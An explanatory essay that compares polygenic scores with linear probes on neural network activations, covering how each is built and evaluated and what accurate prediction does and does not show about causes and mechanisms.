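# Prediction without mechanism in polygenic scores and linear probes

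## How a polygenic score and a linear probe are made

A polygenic score is a single number that estimates a person's tendency toward a trait, such as height or schizophrenia, from many small differences in DNA. A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property of an input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Medical researchers, psychiatrists and social scientists use polygenic scores, while AI researchers use probes in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The two fields have little contact, but both methods multiply each of many measurements by a weight and add up the results, so the arithmetic is almost the same.

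### Variants, alleles and a weight for each marker

Any two people share nearly all of their DNA sequence, but at some positions different people commonly carry different letters. Geneticists call such a position a single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, and the alternative letters its alleles. Most SNPs have two alleles. An allele with a frequency of 0.40 is found at 40% of the copies of that position in a population. People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele (the sex chromosomes complicate this a little).

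A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, tests a very large number of genetic variants, each separately, for association with a trait. Researchers call the variants they measure markers. Bush and Moore (2012) explain in *Genome-Wide Association Studies* that the large majority of SNPs have minimal biological effect and serve to mark a region of the genome.

The study tests one marker at a time. Suppose that people with no copies of some allele average 170.0 cm in height, people with one copy 170.1 cm and people with two copies 170.2 cm. A straight line through those averages has a slope of 0.1 cm per copy, and that slope is the marker's weight. For a disease, the weight is usually the logarithm of an odds ratio, so a weight of 0.10 means that each extra copy is associated with about 1.11 times the odds of disease. Researchers normally include variables such as sex and ancestry in the regression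 to remove some misleading associations, then repeat the process for each marker, perhaps a million times. A million tests will produce many associations that look strong by chance, so researchers usually count a marker as individually significant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is the ordinary threshold of 0.05 divided by a million.

De Vlaming and Groenen (2015), in *The Current and Future Use of Ridge Regression for Prediction*, explain that ordinary least squares cannot handle all the markers in one regression. Studies at the time typically had fewer than 10,000 people and more than 100,000 markers. With more weights than people, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and such a fit has no predictive value for anyone new.

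Taking markers one at a time creates its own problem, because markers can be correlated. Linkage disequilibrium (LD) is correlation between variants, usually near each other on a chromosome, that tend to be inherited together. Suppose allele A has frequency 0.4 and allele B, at a nearby position, has frequency 0.3. If the two were independent, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of chromosomes would carry both. If 25% carry both, the two are in LD, and their squared correlation, r², is about 0.34. The shuffling of chromosomes from one generation to the next gradually breaks up these correlations, fastest between distant positions.

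LD makes a GWAS affordable. According to Bush and Moore, a set of 500,000 to one million SNPs captures more than 80% of the common SNPs in populations of European descent, because each measured marker stands in for its neighbours. A marker can therefore receive a weight merely because it sits near a variant that influences the trait, which they call an indirect association. LD also leads to double counting. In De Vlaming and Groenen's example, ten perfectly correlated SNPs each receive the full weight, so the score counts that stretch of DNA ten times. The common remedy is to keep only markers that correlate weakly with each other.

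### Adding up a score

With the weights in hand, the score for one person takes only multiplication and addition:

score = (weight₁ × count₁) + (weight₂ × count₂) + … 

Each count is the number of copies, 0, 1 or 2, of the allele to which the weight refers. Imagine a score for a disease with three markers, whose weights are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02. A person carries two copies of the first allele, one of the second and none of the third:

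(0.10 × 2) + (−0.05 × 1) + (0.02 × 0) = 0.15

Taken literally, a score of 0.15 means that the odds of disease are about 1.16 times those of someone who carries none of the three alleles, but researchers mostly care about where a person's score falls among other people's scores. Real scores differ from this one mainly in the number of markers, which ranges from a handful to millions. The procedure is still in everyday use. For example, *Polygenic risk scores and Parkinson's disease in South Africa* (2026) thins the markers by LD and p-value, then sums allele counts weighted by the effect sizes from an earlier GWAS.

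### Activations, labels and a probe

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then recalculates each vector. An activation is the vector that one layer computes for a given input. In Meta's Llama-2 family of language models, that vector has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

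To build a probe, a researcher first collects inputs with known labels, such as statements marked "true" or "false", or place names with their latitudes. The researcher runs every input through the network, saves the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a linear model that predicts the label from the activation, leaving the network unchanged.

When the label has two values, the usual choice is logistic regression. *Beyond Liars' Bench (2026)*, a comparison of methods for detecting deception in language models, uses it as the baseline. If h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's output is

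probability = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and summing the results, as in a polygenic score. The function σ maps its input to a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, with an especially heavy penalty for confident wrong answers.

Take a toy network with activations of only three numbers. For one statement the activation is (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), and the fitted probe has weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and constant −0.6:

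(1.0 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −1.2) + (0.8 × 2.0) − 0.6 = 0.9

The function σ turns 0.9 into 0.71, so the probe gives the statement a 71% chance of being true. Scaling the weights to a length of one gives a unit vector, which represents a direction in the space of possible activations. Statements whose activations lie further along that direction get higher probabilities.

A cruder way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. *World Properties without World Models (2026)* uses such difference-of-means directions for pain and emotion, following earlier studies. Each entry in the direction depends on one activation number alone, regardless of its correlations with the others, much as each GWAS weight depends on one marker alone.

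The choice of label greatly affects a probe's accuracy. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%.

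For labels that are quantities, such as latitude or a date, least-squares regression replaces logistic regression. Fitting thousands of weights this way causes the same problem as having too many markers in genetics. Ridge regression deals with this by minimising the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls large weights toward zero. Both fields use ridge regression. Apart from corrections for confounding variables, de Vlaming and Groenen use the same formula as Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, with people and markers in place of inputs and activation numbers.

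### Measuring accuracy

A predictor with thousands of weights can do well on the examples used to fit it by memorising them. Researchers therefore test it on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used in the fitting. Held-out data may still closely resemble the fitting data, for instance when both come from a random split of a single collection of people or sentences. A harder test applies the predictor to a different population or a different kind of text. The source is the population or data used to fit the predictor, and the target is the population or data to which it is applied. Both scores and probes can be less accurate on the target than on the source.

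For a quantity such as height, the standard measure of predictive accuracy is variance explained, written R². It is the share of the variation in height between people that the predictions account for. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means they are perfect. Dudbridge (2013), in *Power and Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Risk Scores*, computes R² as the squared correlation between score and trait, so a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance. For diseases, researchers often report a "pseudo-R²", a similar measure for yes-or-no outcomes. *How to interpret associations between polygenic scores, environmental risks, and phenotypes* (Pingault, Allegrini and colleagues, 2022) reports that the polygenic score for height explains around 20% of the variance, and the one for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder at most 5.5%.

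Probes can reach much higher figures. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and fitted ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude. The probe for the largest model had an R² of 0.911 on held-out places. The same method gave only 0.359 for locations within New York City, many of them obscure. *How High Is 0.6? (2026)* closely reproduced the New York result for the smallest model, with an R² of 0.218 against the published 0.219. High accuracy shows that a property is decodable, meaning that it can be predicted from the activations, but the network may not use it.

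For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.4 for two true statements, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two false ones. It ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

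Even a polygenic score with perfect weights can have an AUROC below 1, because environment and chance also affect who gets a disease. In *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010) calculated the AUROC that a perfect measure of genetic risk would reach for various diseases. This maximum depends on how common and how heritable the disease is. It was 0.84 for unipolar depression and almost exactly 1 for Crohn's disease, a rare inflammation of the bowel.

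### The schizophrenia score of 2009 and the probes of 2016

*Common polygenic variation contributes to risk of schizophrenia* (International Schizophrenia Consortium, 2009), the first major report on polygenic scores, compared the DNA of 3,322 people with schizophrenia and 3,587 people without it. Shaun Purcell led the analysis. None of the markers that the researchers measured directly reached significance individually. One marker, whose alleles they inferred from neighbouring markers, just passed the significance threshold, with a p-value of 4.79 × 10⁻⁸.

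The consortium then tested the markers together. It thinned them to 74,062 with little LD among them, estimated weights in the men, and used those weights to score the women. The best-known version included the 37,655 markers with p-values below 0.5, an extremely lax threshold, and explained about 3% of the variance on a pseudo-R² scale. Weights from the whole sample did about as well in a separate group of European-American patients and controls, explaining 3.2% (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁸). The tiny p-value makes it nearly certain that the score and the disease are associated, but the score predicts the disease only weakly, and the consortium judged such scores to have little value for predicting an individual's risk.

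The score predicted schizophrenia better as the researchers included markers with weaker associations. This suggested that thousands of variants with very small effects contribute to the disorder, but it did not show which ones. Dudbridge later calculated that the same pattern could appear even if 90% of the markers had no effect. The International Schizophrenia Consortium had used the term "score" rather than "risk" because it could not separate the minority of true risk alleles from the unassociated variants.

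Larger samples have since improved the weights. In *Polygene Risk Scores*, Woodward and Kendler (2023) cite a schizophrenia score, built from nearly 80,000 patients and 250,000 controls, that predicts over 7% of the variance. They also cite a score for educational attainment, built from more than three million people, that predicts 13% of the variance in people of similar ancestry.

Linear probes under that name go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a linear classifier at each layer of networks that classify images, to predict the category of the image. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points, which take readings without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

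A layer can only pass on or lose information about the image, but later layers put the category into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Alain and Bengio distinguish the amount of information from its form. A photograph of a lion and a printout of the file's raw bytes can hold the same information, but a person can readily recognise the lion only in the photograph. Layers can make the category easier to pick out even without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, still with its random initial settings, the early layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

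A score can thus predict schizophrenia without identifying the variants responsible, and a probe can read digits out of a network that has learned nothing. This leaves open what we can learn from accurate prediction about the causes of a trait or the workings of a network, and when the accuracy will hold for people or text unlike those used to estimate the weights.

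## Predicting, tracking, causing and explaining

Someone who says that a measurement X is linked to an outcome Y could mean any of four things:

- X predicts Y: in some population, knowing X lets us guess Y more accurately than we could without it.
- X tracks the causes of Y: X predicts Y because it correlates with something that causes Y, although X itself does not.
- X causes Y: an intervention that changed X, and changed other things only by way of X, would change Y.
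- We know the mechanism: we can name the intermediate causes and steps by which X produces Y.

The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher of science Woodward and the psychiatric geneticist Kendler. Prediction does not require tracking. A cough, for example, predicts a chest infection mainly because it is an effect of the infection rather than a cause.

A barometer's reading tracks a coming storm without causing it. The reading falls before the storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both. Madole and Harden (2023), in *Building causal knowledge in behavior genetics*, use this example to show why it is not enough to ask whether the storm would have come if the reading had stayed high. The natural answer is no, even though the reading does not cause the storm. The test that counts is whether changing the reading would change the weather, and pushing the needle down by hand would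 not. We know exactly how pressure moves the needle, but there is no mechanism by which the reading produces the storm.

Aspirin relieves headaches, and people knew this long before anyone knew how. Woodward and Kendler use it to show that a causal claim requires only that giving people the drug makes a difference to their headaches. The mechanism was not found until 1971, when John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain. Aspirin also shows that a cause can be a misleading predictor. If we only recorded who took an aspirin this morning, the people who took one would probably have more headaches than everyone else, because headaches lead people to take aspirin.

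Researchers are still at the earlier stage with lithium. A psychiatrist reported in 1949 that it calmed manic patients, and dozens of controlled trials have since made it a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. According to Madole and Harden, it works for fewer than one patient in three, and its mechanism is largely unknown.

### Is a marker a cause?

For a genetic marker, the relevant intervention would change one letter of DNA. Woodward and Kendler imagine an experimenter replacing a C with a G at one position in one person's genome at the moment of conception, leaving the rest of the genome and the environment alone. If some trait then turns out differently, the letter is a cause of that trait in that person. Philosophers call this the interventionist criterion.

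A GWAS studies whole populations, however, and the same replacement may affect people differently because the rest of their DNA differs. Woodward and Kendler therefore rely on the average causal effect. Imagine dividing a large number of fertilised eggs into two groups at random, then giving everyone in one group a C and everyone in the other a G:

average causal effect = (mean of Y if everyone gets C) − (mean of Y if everyone gets G)

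Suppose that having C rather than G makes half the population 0.4 cm taller and the other half 0.2 cm shorter. The average causal effect is 0.1 cm. In another population, where a third of people gain 0.4 cm and two thirds lose 0.2 cm, the average is zero, even though the letter affects everybody's height. So an average effect is specific to a population, and the effect on a given person may have the opposite sign.

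Woodward and Kendler conclude that most markers are not causes by this standard, usually because of LD. If a marker is only near a variant that affects the trait, editing the marker alone would not change the trait. They cite large studies of depression and schizophrenia in which researchers could identify fewer than 10% of the associated variants as likely causes. The true proportion could be higher, since LD also makes causes hard to recognise. Ancestry can produce misleading associations too. A variant that is more common in people of Chinese ancestry will correlate with skill at using chopsticks, but editing it would not change that skill.

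It is even harder to say what it would mean for a whole score to be a cause. Suppose each copy of allele A adds 0.10 to the score, each copy of allele B subtracts 0.05, and a person has one copy of A and two of B. An experimenter could raise this person's score by 0.10 by adding a copy of A or by removing both copies of B. If B affects the disease and A only sits near a variant that does, only the edit to B changes the person's risk. The effect of raising the score by 0.10 therefore has no single value, as Woodward and Kendler point out.

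A score can still track causes, because its markers are in LD with nearby causal variants. Woodward and Kendler hold that a good score should predict the trait because it tracks genetic causes. A score for educational attainment that worked only because it reflected the homes people grew up in would fail this requirement, however accurate it was. Comparing siblings helps to distinguish such a score from one that tracks genetic causes.

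A variable that tracks a cause without being one can be useful as a statistical control. Ross, Kendler and Woodward (2023), in *Polygene risk scores and randomized experiments*, give an example from research on American voters in the mid-twentieth century, which often included a variable for living in the South. Living there did not cause people's votes in any ordinary sense, but it correlated with things that did, such as racial attitudes, so researchers could control for it to isolate the influence of income. Researchers studying environmental effects can likewise use a polygenic score to control for unknown genetic influences, although a score that captures a small part of those influences leaves the rest uncontrolled.

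### Stability and specificity

Causal relationships also differ in stability, the extent to which they persist when background conditions change. The genetic cause of Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, is extremely stable. A person with enough repeats of a short DNA sequence in one gene will eventually develop the disease, whatever their other genes or environment. Bourrat (2020), in *Causation and Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Heritability*, contrasts this with malignant hyperthermia, in which a mutation can cause a dangerous fever and rigid muscles, but only under general anaesthesia.

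A thought experiment from the 1970s imagines a society that underfeeds red-haired children and keeps them out of good schools. In that society, variants for red hair cause low educational attainment by the interventionist criterion, because replacing those variants in a child would lead to more schooling. Some philosophers refuse to call this genetic causation. Woodward and Kendler accept that it is, but they stress that the relationship is unstable and would disappear if the discrimination ended. On their view, the belief that genes fix our fate is a claim about stability, and evidence that a gene is a cause does not establish that claim. A polygenic score would not separate stable causes from unstable ones either, because it would add the effect of discrimination to any effects on brain development and give only the total.

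A cause is specific to the extent that it has only one kind of effect within some range of interest. The Huntington's mutation, for example, causes one disease. Mutations in the gene FOXP2 are less specific. They became famous for impairing language, but Bourrat notes that they can also make it hard to button a shirt or tie shoelaces, and that the gene is involved in lung and gut development.

Woodward and Kendler extend both ideas from causes to predictors. A score is stable if it predicts equally well in other populations and circumstances, and specific if it predicts one trait rather than many. Patterns of LD vary between populations, so a score can lose accuracy even where the underlying causes work the same way. Woodward and Kendler suggest that poor transfer is a sign of non-causal associations or unstable causes, and that good transfer is a sign of genuine causes. They are right that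 neither is proof, because a barometer is a stable predictor of storms but doesn't cause them, and the hyperthermia mutation is a real cause that would predict nothing in a population without anaesthetics.

Polygenic scores for psychiatric disorders are not very specific. *The next 10 years of behavioural genomic research* (Plomin, 2022) describes an analysis that estimated the genetic correlation between each pair of 11 psychiatric disorders, where 1 means that the genetic influences on the two disorders coincide completely. The correlation was 0.68 for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and averaged 0.28 over all 55 pairs. A score for schizophrenia will therefore tend to predict bipolar disorder as well, though Woodward and Kendler think such scores are very unlikely to predict height or heart disease. Among patients with bipolar disorder, those with psychotic symptoms have higher schizophrenia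 scores than those without them.

### Two arguments for a causal reading

Bourrat argues that a GWAS can emulate an intervention. Suppose a study is very large and a marker is independent of everything else that affects the trait. People with different versions of the marker will then have the same environments and the same other genes on average, so any difference in the trait must come from the marker. The argument is valid, but LD and differences in ancestry both violate the assumption of independence. A larger sample does not fix either problem, because it only makes the estimate of a misleading association more precise.

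Bourrat acknowledges both problems and says an associated marker is not guaranteed to be a cause. He thinks that larger samples, studies in different populations and better statistical methods can reduce the difficulty. Woodward and Kendler are more doubtful, because they think statistical correction alone rarely gives reliable causal conclusions. They think researchers need evidence of some process in the world that works like an intervention.

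Madole and Harden believe that inheritance is such a process. Each parent has two versions of every stretch of DNA, and chance determines which one a child receives. They compare this to a randomised controlled trial, in which chance determines who receives a treatment. If siblings who inherited different versions differ on average in a trait, we can read the difference as an average causal effect.

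Madole and Harden call such causes "shallow". Their effects vary from person to person and depend on many other causes, and finding them reveals nothing about how they work. But they think social scientists routinely accept environmental causes that are just as shallow. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly assigned disadvantaged children to an intensive preschool programme or to no preschool. By age 40, the preschool group had over 50% fewer arrests than the control group. Yet three of the six people with the most criminal charges had attended the preschool, and nobody knows how lessons at age four affected crime decades later.

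The main objection is that children inherit long stretches of chromosome rather than single letters of DNA. Ross and colleagues liken this to a trial in which each participant receives a bottle of mixed drugs. If the groups end up different, something in the bottles made a difference, but we do not know what. Madole and Harden had anticipated this problem. They treat a marker as a measurement of a cause somewhere in its stretch of DNA, and compare it to research on the Dutch famine of 1944–45, which used men's dates and places of birth to work out whose mothers had gone hungry during pregnancy. Writing down a date of birth has no effect on health. Ross and colleagues respond that naming the whole stretch as the cause is like saying that something in the refrigerator causes a smell, which is true but not very informative.

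Madole and Harden (2023) argue in *Causal complexity in human research*, a reply to 23 commentaries, that social programmes are mixtures too. A therapist adapts each session to the patient, and the Michigan programme combined classes with home visits and parent groups. Madole and Harden agree that such mixtures make mechanisms much harder to trace, but deny that the difficulty is unique to genetics.

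This is a good reply on the narrow question of inference, because randomly assigning a mixture does show whether something in it matters. In practice, though, a city can offer the whole preschool programme again without knowing which part works, whereas nobody can give people stretches of chromosome. The argument also applies only to comparisons within families. Most scores take their weights from unrelated people, and random inheritance does not make one family's environment similar to another's. The two sides agree more than they appear to about the status of a typical marker. Both regard it as an indicator of some unidentified variant nearby, which is what Woodward and Kendler mean by tracking.

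### The case for prediction alone

Plomin and von Stumm (2021), in *Polygenic scores*, argue that for many purposes none of this matters. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Prediction and explanation are different goals. Prediction aims to account for as much variance as possible, and explanation aims to find causes.
2. A score can predict behaviour even if we know nothing about what happens between genes and behaviour.
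3. Once we have chosen a trait and a population, any inherited difference that predicts the trait belongs in the score, whatever the reason for the association.
4. Scores already predict well enough to be useful, and they will improve.
5. Prediction is a necessary first step towards explanation.

They conclude that scores are valuable without explanation, and that critics who call them "confounded" as predictors are confusing the two goals.

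The history of genetics supports the second premise. In the 1990s, researchers chose "candidate" genes that seemed likely to affect behaviour, usually because of a role in brain chemistry, and published thousands of studies of them. Plomin writes that these studies failed to replicate. Progress came from GWAS, which test markers without a hypothesis about what they do. Plomin and von Stumm also point to machine learning as a field that openly values prediction without explanation.

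The third premise is the most controversial. Geneticists normally try to remove the effects of ancestry from a GWAS, but Plomin and von Stumm argue that someone who only wants to predict has no reason to. Even in the chopsticks example, where they agree that culture is the explanation, they consider the DNA differences a legitimate source of prediction. This is consistent as far as prediction goes, but it fits badly with their description of scores as assessing people's "genetic propensities", since a chopstick score that works because of culture does not measure a genetic propensity to use chopsticks.

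Woodward and Kendler object to such language for a related reason. Words like "potential" and "propensity", if they have a clear meaning, concern how people would turn out in other circumstances, which accurate prediction in one population does not establish. Similar wording is still common. For example, Klinkhammer, Mayr and Maj (2026), in *An introduction to polygenic scores*, say that scores let researchers estimate "genetic predisposition".

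Plomin and von Stumm acknowledge that even a score that explains 10% of the variance leaves a great deal of uncertainty about any individual. They put more weight on the extremes, where 25% of people in the lowest tenth on a score for educational attainment go to university, compared with 75% in the highest tenth. A score for school performance predicts 15% of the variance in test results at age 16, while official ratings of school quality in the UK, which parents use to choose schools, predict 4%. More recently, *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) put the best figure for cognitive and educational outcomes at 18% of the variance.

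The odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis are 4.6 times as high in the top tenth of polygenic scores as in the bottom tenth. The disorder is rare, so even people in the top tenth are unlikely to develop it. If 0.5% of the bottom tenth develop it, then about 2.3% of the top tenth do.

Plomin and von Stumm concede that a score's correlation with a trait need not be causal, and they agree that the long-term goal is to trace the pathways from DNA through the brain to behaviour. They also accept that ancestry and family effects are confounders for anyone who uses genetic data to infer causes. They treat a score's accuracy in other populations as a separate question.

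They do claim one causal advantage for scores. Nothing in a person's behaviour or environment can change the DNA they inherited, so the trait cannot cause the score. Turkheimer, in *Behavior Causes Genes!*, calls this claim, which Plomin had also made elsewhere, "obviously incorrect". It seems right for a single person after conception, but the behaviour of earlier generations, such as who had children with whom, affects which variants people inherit. Even without reverse causation, a score and a trait can correlate because they share a common cause. For example, ancestry can be connected both to someone's DNA and to their use of chopsticks.

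Plomin and von Stumm hope that polygenic scores will become an early warning system that helps prevent problems. A warning requires only prediction, but prevention also requires a treatment or policy that works, which the score does not supply. Plomin himself writes that causes are not necessarily related to cures. Serpico (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, argues that we should not judge scores by predictive accuracy alone, because precision medicine is meant to use them to guide personalised interventions.

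### Applying the four claims to a probe

The same distinctions apply to a linear probe after one adjustment. A person's DNA comes before the trait that a polygenic score predicts, but a probe usually predicts something that comes before the activations it reads. The truth of a statement, for example, is a fact about the input from which the network computes its activations, so changing an activation cannot make a false statement true. To ask whether a direction is a cause, we need Y to be something that happens later in the network, such as its answer when a user asks whether the statement is true.

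Take a probe that predicts this answer from the activations at a middle layer. Each claim about its direction calls for a different test:

| Claim | What it means here | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | An activation's position along the direction helps us guess the answer | New statements; no intervention |
| Tracks causes | The direction correlates with other activity that affects the answer, but has no effect itself | Change the other activity and see whether the answer changes, then shift the activation along the direction alone and check that it does not |
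| Causes | The position along the direction affects the answer | Shift the activation along the direction, leave the rest of it unchanged, run the later layers and compare the answers |
| Known mechanism | We know the steps by which later layers turn this position into an answer | Block or alter each proposed step during the shift and check that the effect changes as expected |

We can test what the probe responds to by editing the input. If we change "Paris is in France" to "Tokyo is in France" and the probe's output drops, the cause could be that the sentence is now false or that it contains a new word. "Lyon is in France" also contains a new word but is still true, so comparing many edits of both kinds can separate the two explanations. Even a probe that responds only to truth might read a direction that the network never uses.

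Causal claims are much easier to test in a network than in people. We can never see how the same person would have turned out with a different letter of DNA, so geneticists have to compare groups. But a researcher can run a network on the same statement twice, with and without the shift, and observe both results. Averaging the differences over many statements gives an average causal effect, and the individual differences show whether an average near zero is the result of large effects cancelling out.

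The effect of raising a probe's output is as poorly defined as the effect of raising a polygenic score, because different changes can raise it by the same amount. If a probe gives one activation a weight of 1.0 and another a weight of 0.5, adding 0.5 to the first or 1.0 to the second raises the weighted sum by 0.5, but the later layers may respond quite differently to these two changes. Specifying a shift along the probe's direction removes the ambiguity, though the network may respond more strongly to a different change.

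Stability and specificity also apply to probes. A stable probe stays accurate on new kinds of text, and a specific one responds to truth but not to other properties, such as how familiar a statement is. The effect of an intervention can also be stable or specific. A shift along the probe's direction that makes the network answer "true" more often might also make it say "yes" to all other questions, in which case the direction affects agreement in general.

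## Why a polygenic score reveals little about biology

A biologist with a polygenic score for height has only a list of markers and their weights, whereas a researcher with a probe can intervene on the network. To find the mechanism behind one of those weights, the biologist has to identify the variant that affects height, the gene it acts on, and the steps that lead from that gene to longer bones. Each of these is hard to identify. A person's score also hides which variants they carry, because it adds the effects of all the markers into one number.

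### From marker to causal variant

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, estimated how many of the SNPs associated with height actually affect it. From a large GWAS, they calculated that 62% of common SNPs are associated with height. SNPs in LD with many others were more likely to be associated, as we would expect if most SNPs are associated only because they are in LD with a causal SNP. By fitting a curve to this pattern, they estimated that only about 3.8% of SNPs affect height themselves, or roughly one for every sixteen associated with it. This estimate is rough because it depends on simplifying assumptions.

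Fine-mapping is the statistical attempt to pick out the causal variant from its correlated neighbours. Suppose that variant B affects a trait, variant A does nothing, and the two are correlated, with an r² of 0.9. On average, A will explain 90% as much of the variance as B, so in a study of moderate size A can easily show the stronger association by chance. A larger sample helps, but if r² is 1, no sample from that population can separate them, because everyone who carries one also carries the other. Fine-mapping therefore often produces a list of candidates, each with a probability of being causal.

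For prediction in the same population, this hardly matters. A score that contains A instead of B captures 90% of B's contribution.

### From variant to gene

Even knowing that a variant is causal may not reveal which gene it affects. *Mapping the functional impact of non-coding regulatory elements in primary T cells* reports that more than 90% of disease-associated variants lie in non-coding DNA, which does not code for protein. Many fall in regulatory elements, stretches of DNA that raise or lower gene activity. An element can act on a gene tens of thousands of DNA letters away, and can even lie inside one gene while regulating another.

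Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, found a case of this in human T cells, a type of immune cell. They used CRISPR interference, which silences a chosen stretch of DNA without cutting it, on 1,032 regulatory elements, most of them containing variants linked to immune diseases. One element, inside the gene PDE4A, contains variants associated with Crohn's disease. Silencing it did not affect PDE4A but slightly lowered the activity of TYK2, a gene 56,000 letters away that is already the target of a psoriasis drug. A researcher who assumed those variants acted on the gene around them would have studied the wrong gene.

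Choosing a nearby gene is also unreliable. Moonen and colleagues listed 3,703 pairs of an element and a gene within 100,000 letters of each other, and confirmed 434 of them (about 12%) by experiment. They confirmed 35% of the pairs in which natural variants in the element were already known to correlate with the gene's activity in T cells, but there were only 123 such pairs. Some of the unconfirmed pairs may be real, since the effects of regulatory elements are often too weak to detect.

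Researchers usually look for variants that correlate with a nearby gene's activity in ordinary tissue samples. *The missing link between genetic association and regulatory function* argues that such effects on baseline activity explain only a minority of genetic associations. The others may involve effects limited to certain cell types, stages of development or conditions, so a tissue sample from a healthy adult could miss them.

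### The omnigenic model

Geneticists once expected the variants behind a disease to cluster in a few biological pathways. In 1999, a study of autistic siblings concluded that 15 or more places in the genome might be involved, which seemed like a lot at the time. Boyle and colleagues later argued that for many traits, so many places are involved that they include most of the genes active in the relevant tissues.

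Boyle and colleagues drew part of their evidence from height. Researchers had found 697 regions of the genome that were each significantly associated with height, but together these explained only 16% of the variance. Most of the heritability, the share of variation in a trait that genetic differences account for, came from common variants with weaker associations. Boyle and colleagues compared the direction of each SNP's effect in the large GWAS with its direction in a separate group of people. Even for SNPs with p-values around 0.5, the directions tended to match. The median SNP was associated with a difference of 0.14 mm, a tenth of the figure for significant SNPs. They estimated that more than 100,000 SNPs have independent effects on height. A smaller study of families gave similar results, so differences in ancestry are unlikely to explain the pattern.

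The researchers also examined schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. Variants in DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing to heritability, as expected. But DNA that is active in most tissues contributed about as much as DNA that is active only in the relevant one. For schizophrenia, genes active mainly in the brain contributed more per SNP, while broadly active genes contributed more in total because there are more of them. When they sorted genes by function, the largest categories contributed the most heritability, and the top category for all three diseases was the largest one, "protein binding".

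Rare, large-effect variants linked to schizophrenia clustered in genes involved in synapses, the connections between nerve cells. By contrast, the 108 regions that a GWAS had linked to the disorder included some relevant genes but showed no significant clustering in any functional category.

Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain this. In their model, a modest number of "core" genes affect a disease directly. All the other genes active in the relevant cells are "peripheral" and affect it by changing how the core genes work. Genes regulate one another through dense networks, in which a few steps connect almost any two genes. A variant that changes one gene's activity will therefore slightly change the activity of many others, probably including some core genes.

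Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their small effects can add up to most of the heritability. If a core gene contributes 20 times as much heritability as a peripheral gene, then at a ratio of 100 to 1, core genes account for 20 parts out of 120, or 17% of the total.

There is strong evidence that heritability is spread widely across the genome. The explanation for this was more speculative in 2017, because researchers knew little about how small changes in gene activity travel through a network.

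### The same model with numbers

Liu, Li and Pritchard (2018), in *Trans effects on gene expression can drive omnigenic inheritance*, turned the idea into an equation. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the activity levels of the core genes in one person:

trait = population average + γ₁ × (x₁ − average x₁) + γ₂ × (x₂ − average x₂) + … + random effects

Each γ is the effect on the trait of one extra unit of that gene's activity. Peripheral genes have no terms of their own and matter only because they change the x values. If one copy of a variant changes the activity of the first core gene by β₁, the second by β₂ and so on, its total effect on the trait is

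effect of variant = (β₁ × γ₁) + (β₂ × γ₂) + …

For example, a variant might raise the first gene's activity by 0.02 units, with γ₁ = 3, and the second gene's by 0.01 units, with γ₂ = −4. Its total effect is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. Another variant might act on a third gene alone and also have an effect of 0.02. A GWAS would estimate the same weight for both. Liu and colleagues note that a polygenic score has one value per SNP because nobody knows which genes are core or what the βs and γs are. A description of the mechanism would need those values, and we can't work them out from the total effect.

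The equation also gives an estimate of how much heritability comes through peripheral genes. Earlier studies had found that about 70% of the genetic variation in a typical gene's activity comes from variants that act through other genes, usually far away in the genome, and the rest comes from variants near the gene. If core genes vary independently of one another, about 70% of the trait's heritability also comes from distant variants.

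If core genes tend to rise and fall together, distant variants can account for a much higher share of the variance. The variance of a sum contains one term for each gene and one for each ordered pair of genes, so 100 core genes give 100 single terms and 9,900 pair terms. Suppose each gene contributes 1 unit of variance, of which 0.3 comes from nearby variants, and each pair contributes 0.1 units, all from distant variants. The total is 100 + 990 = 1,090 units, and nearby variants account for 30 of them, or less than 3%.

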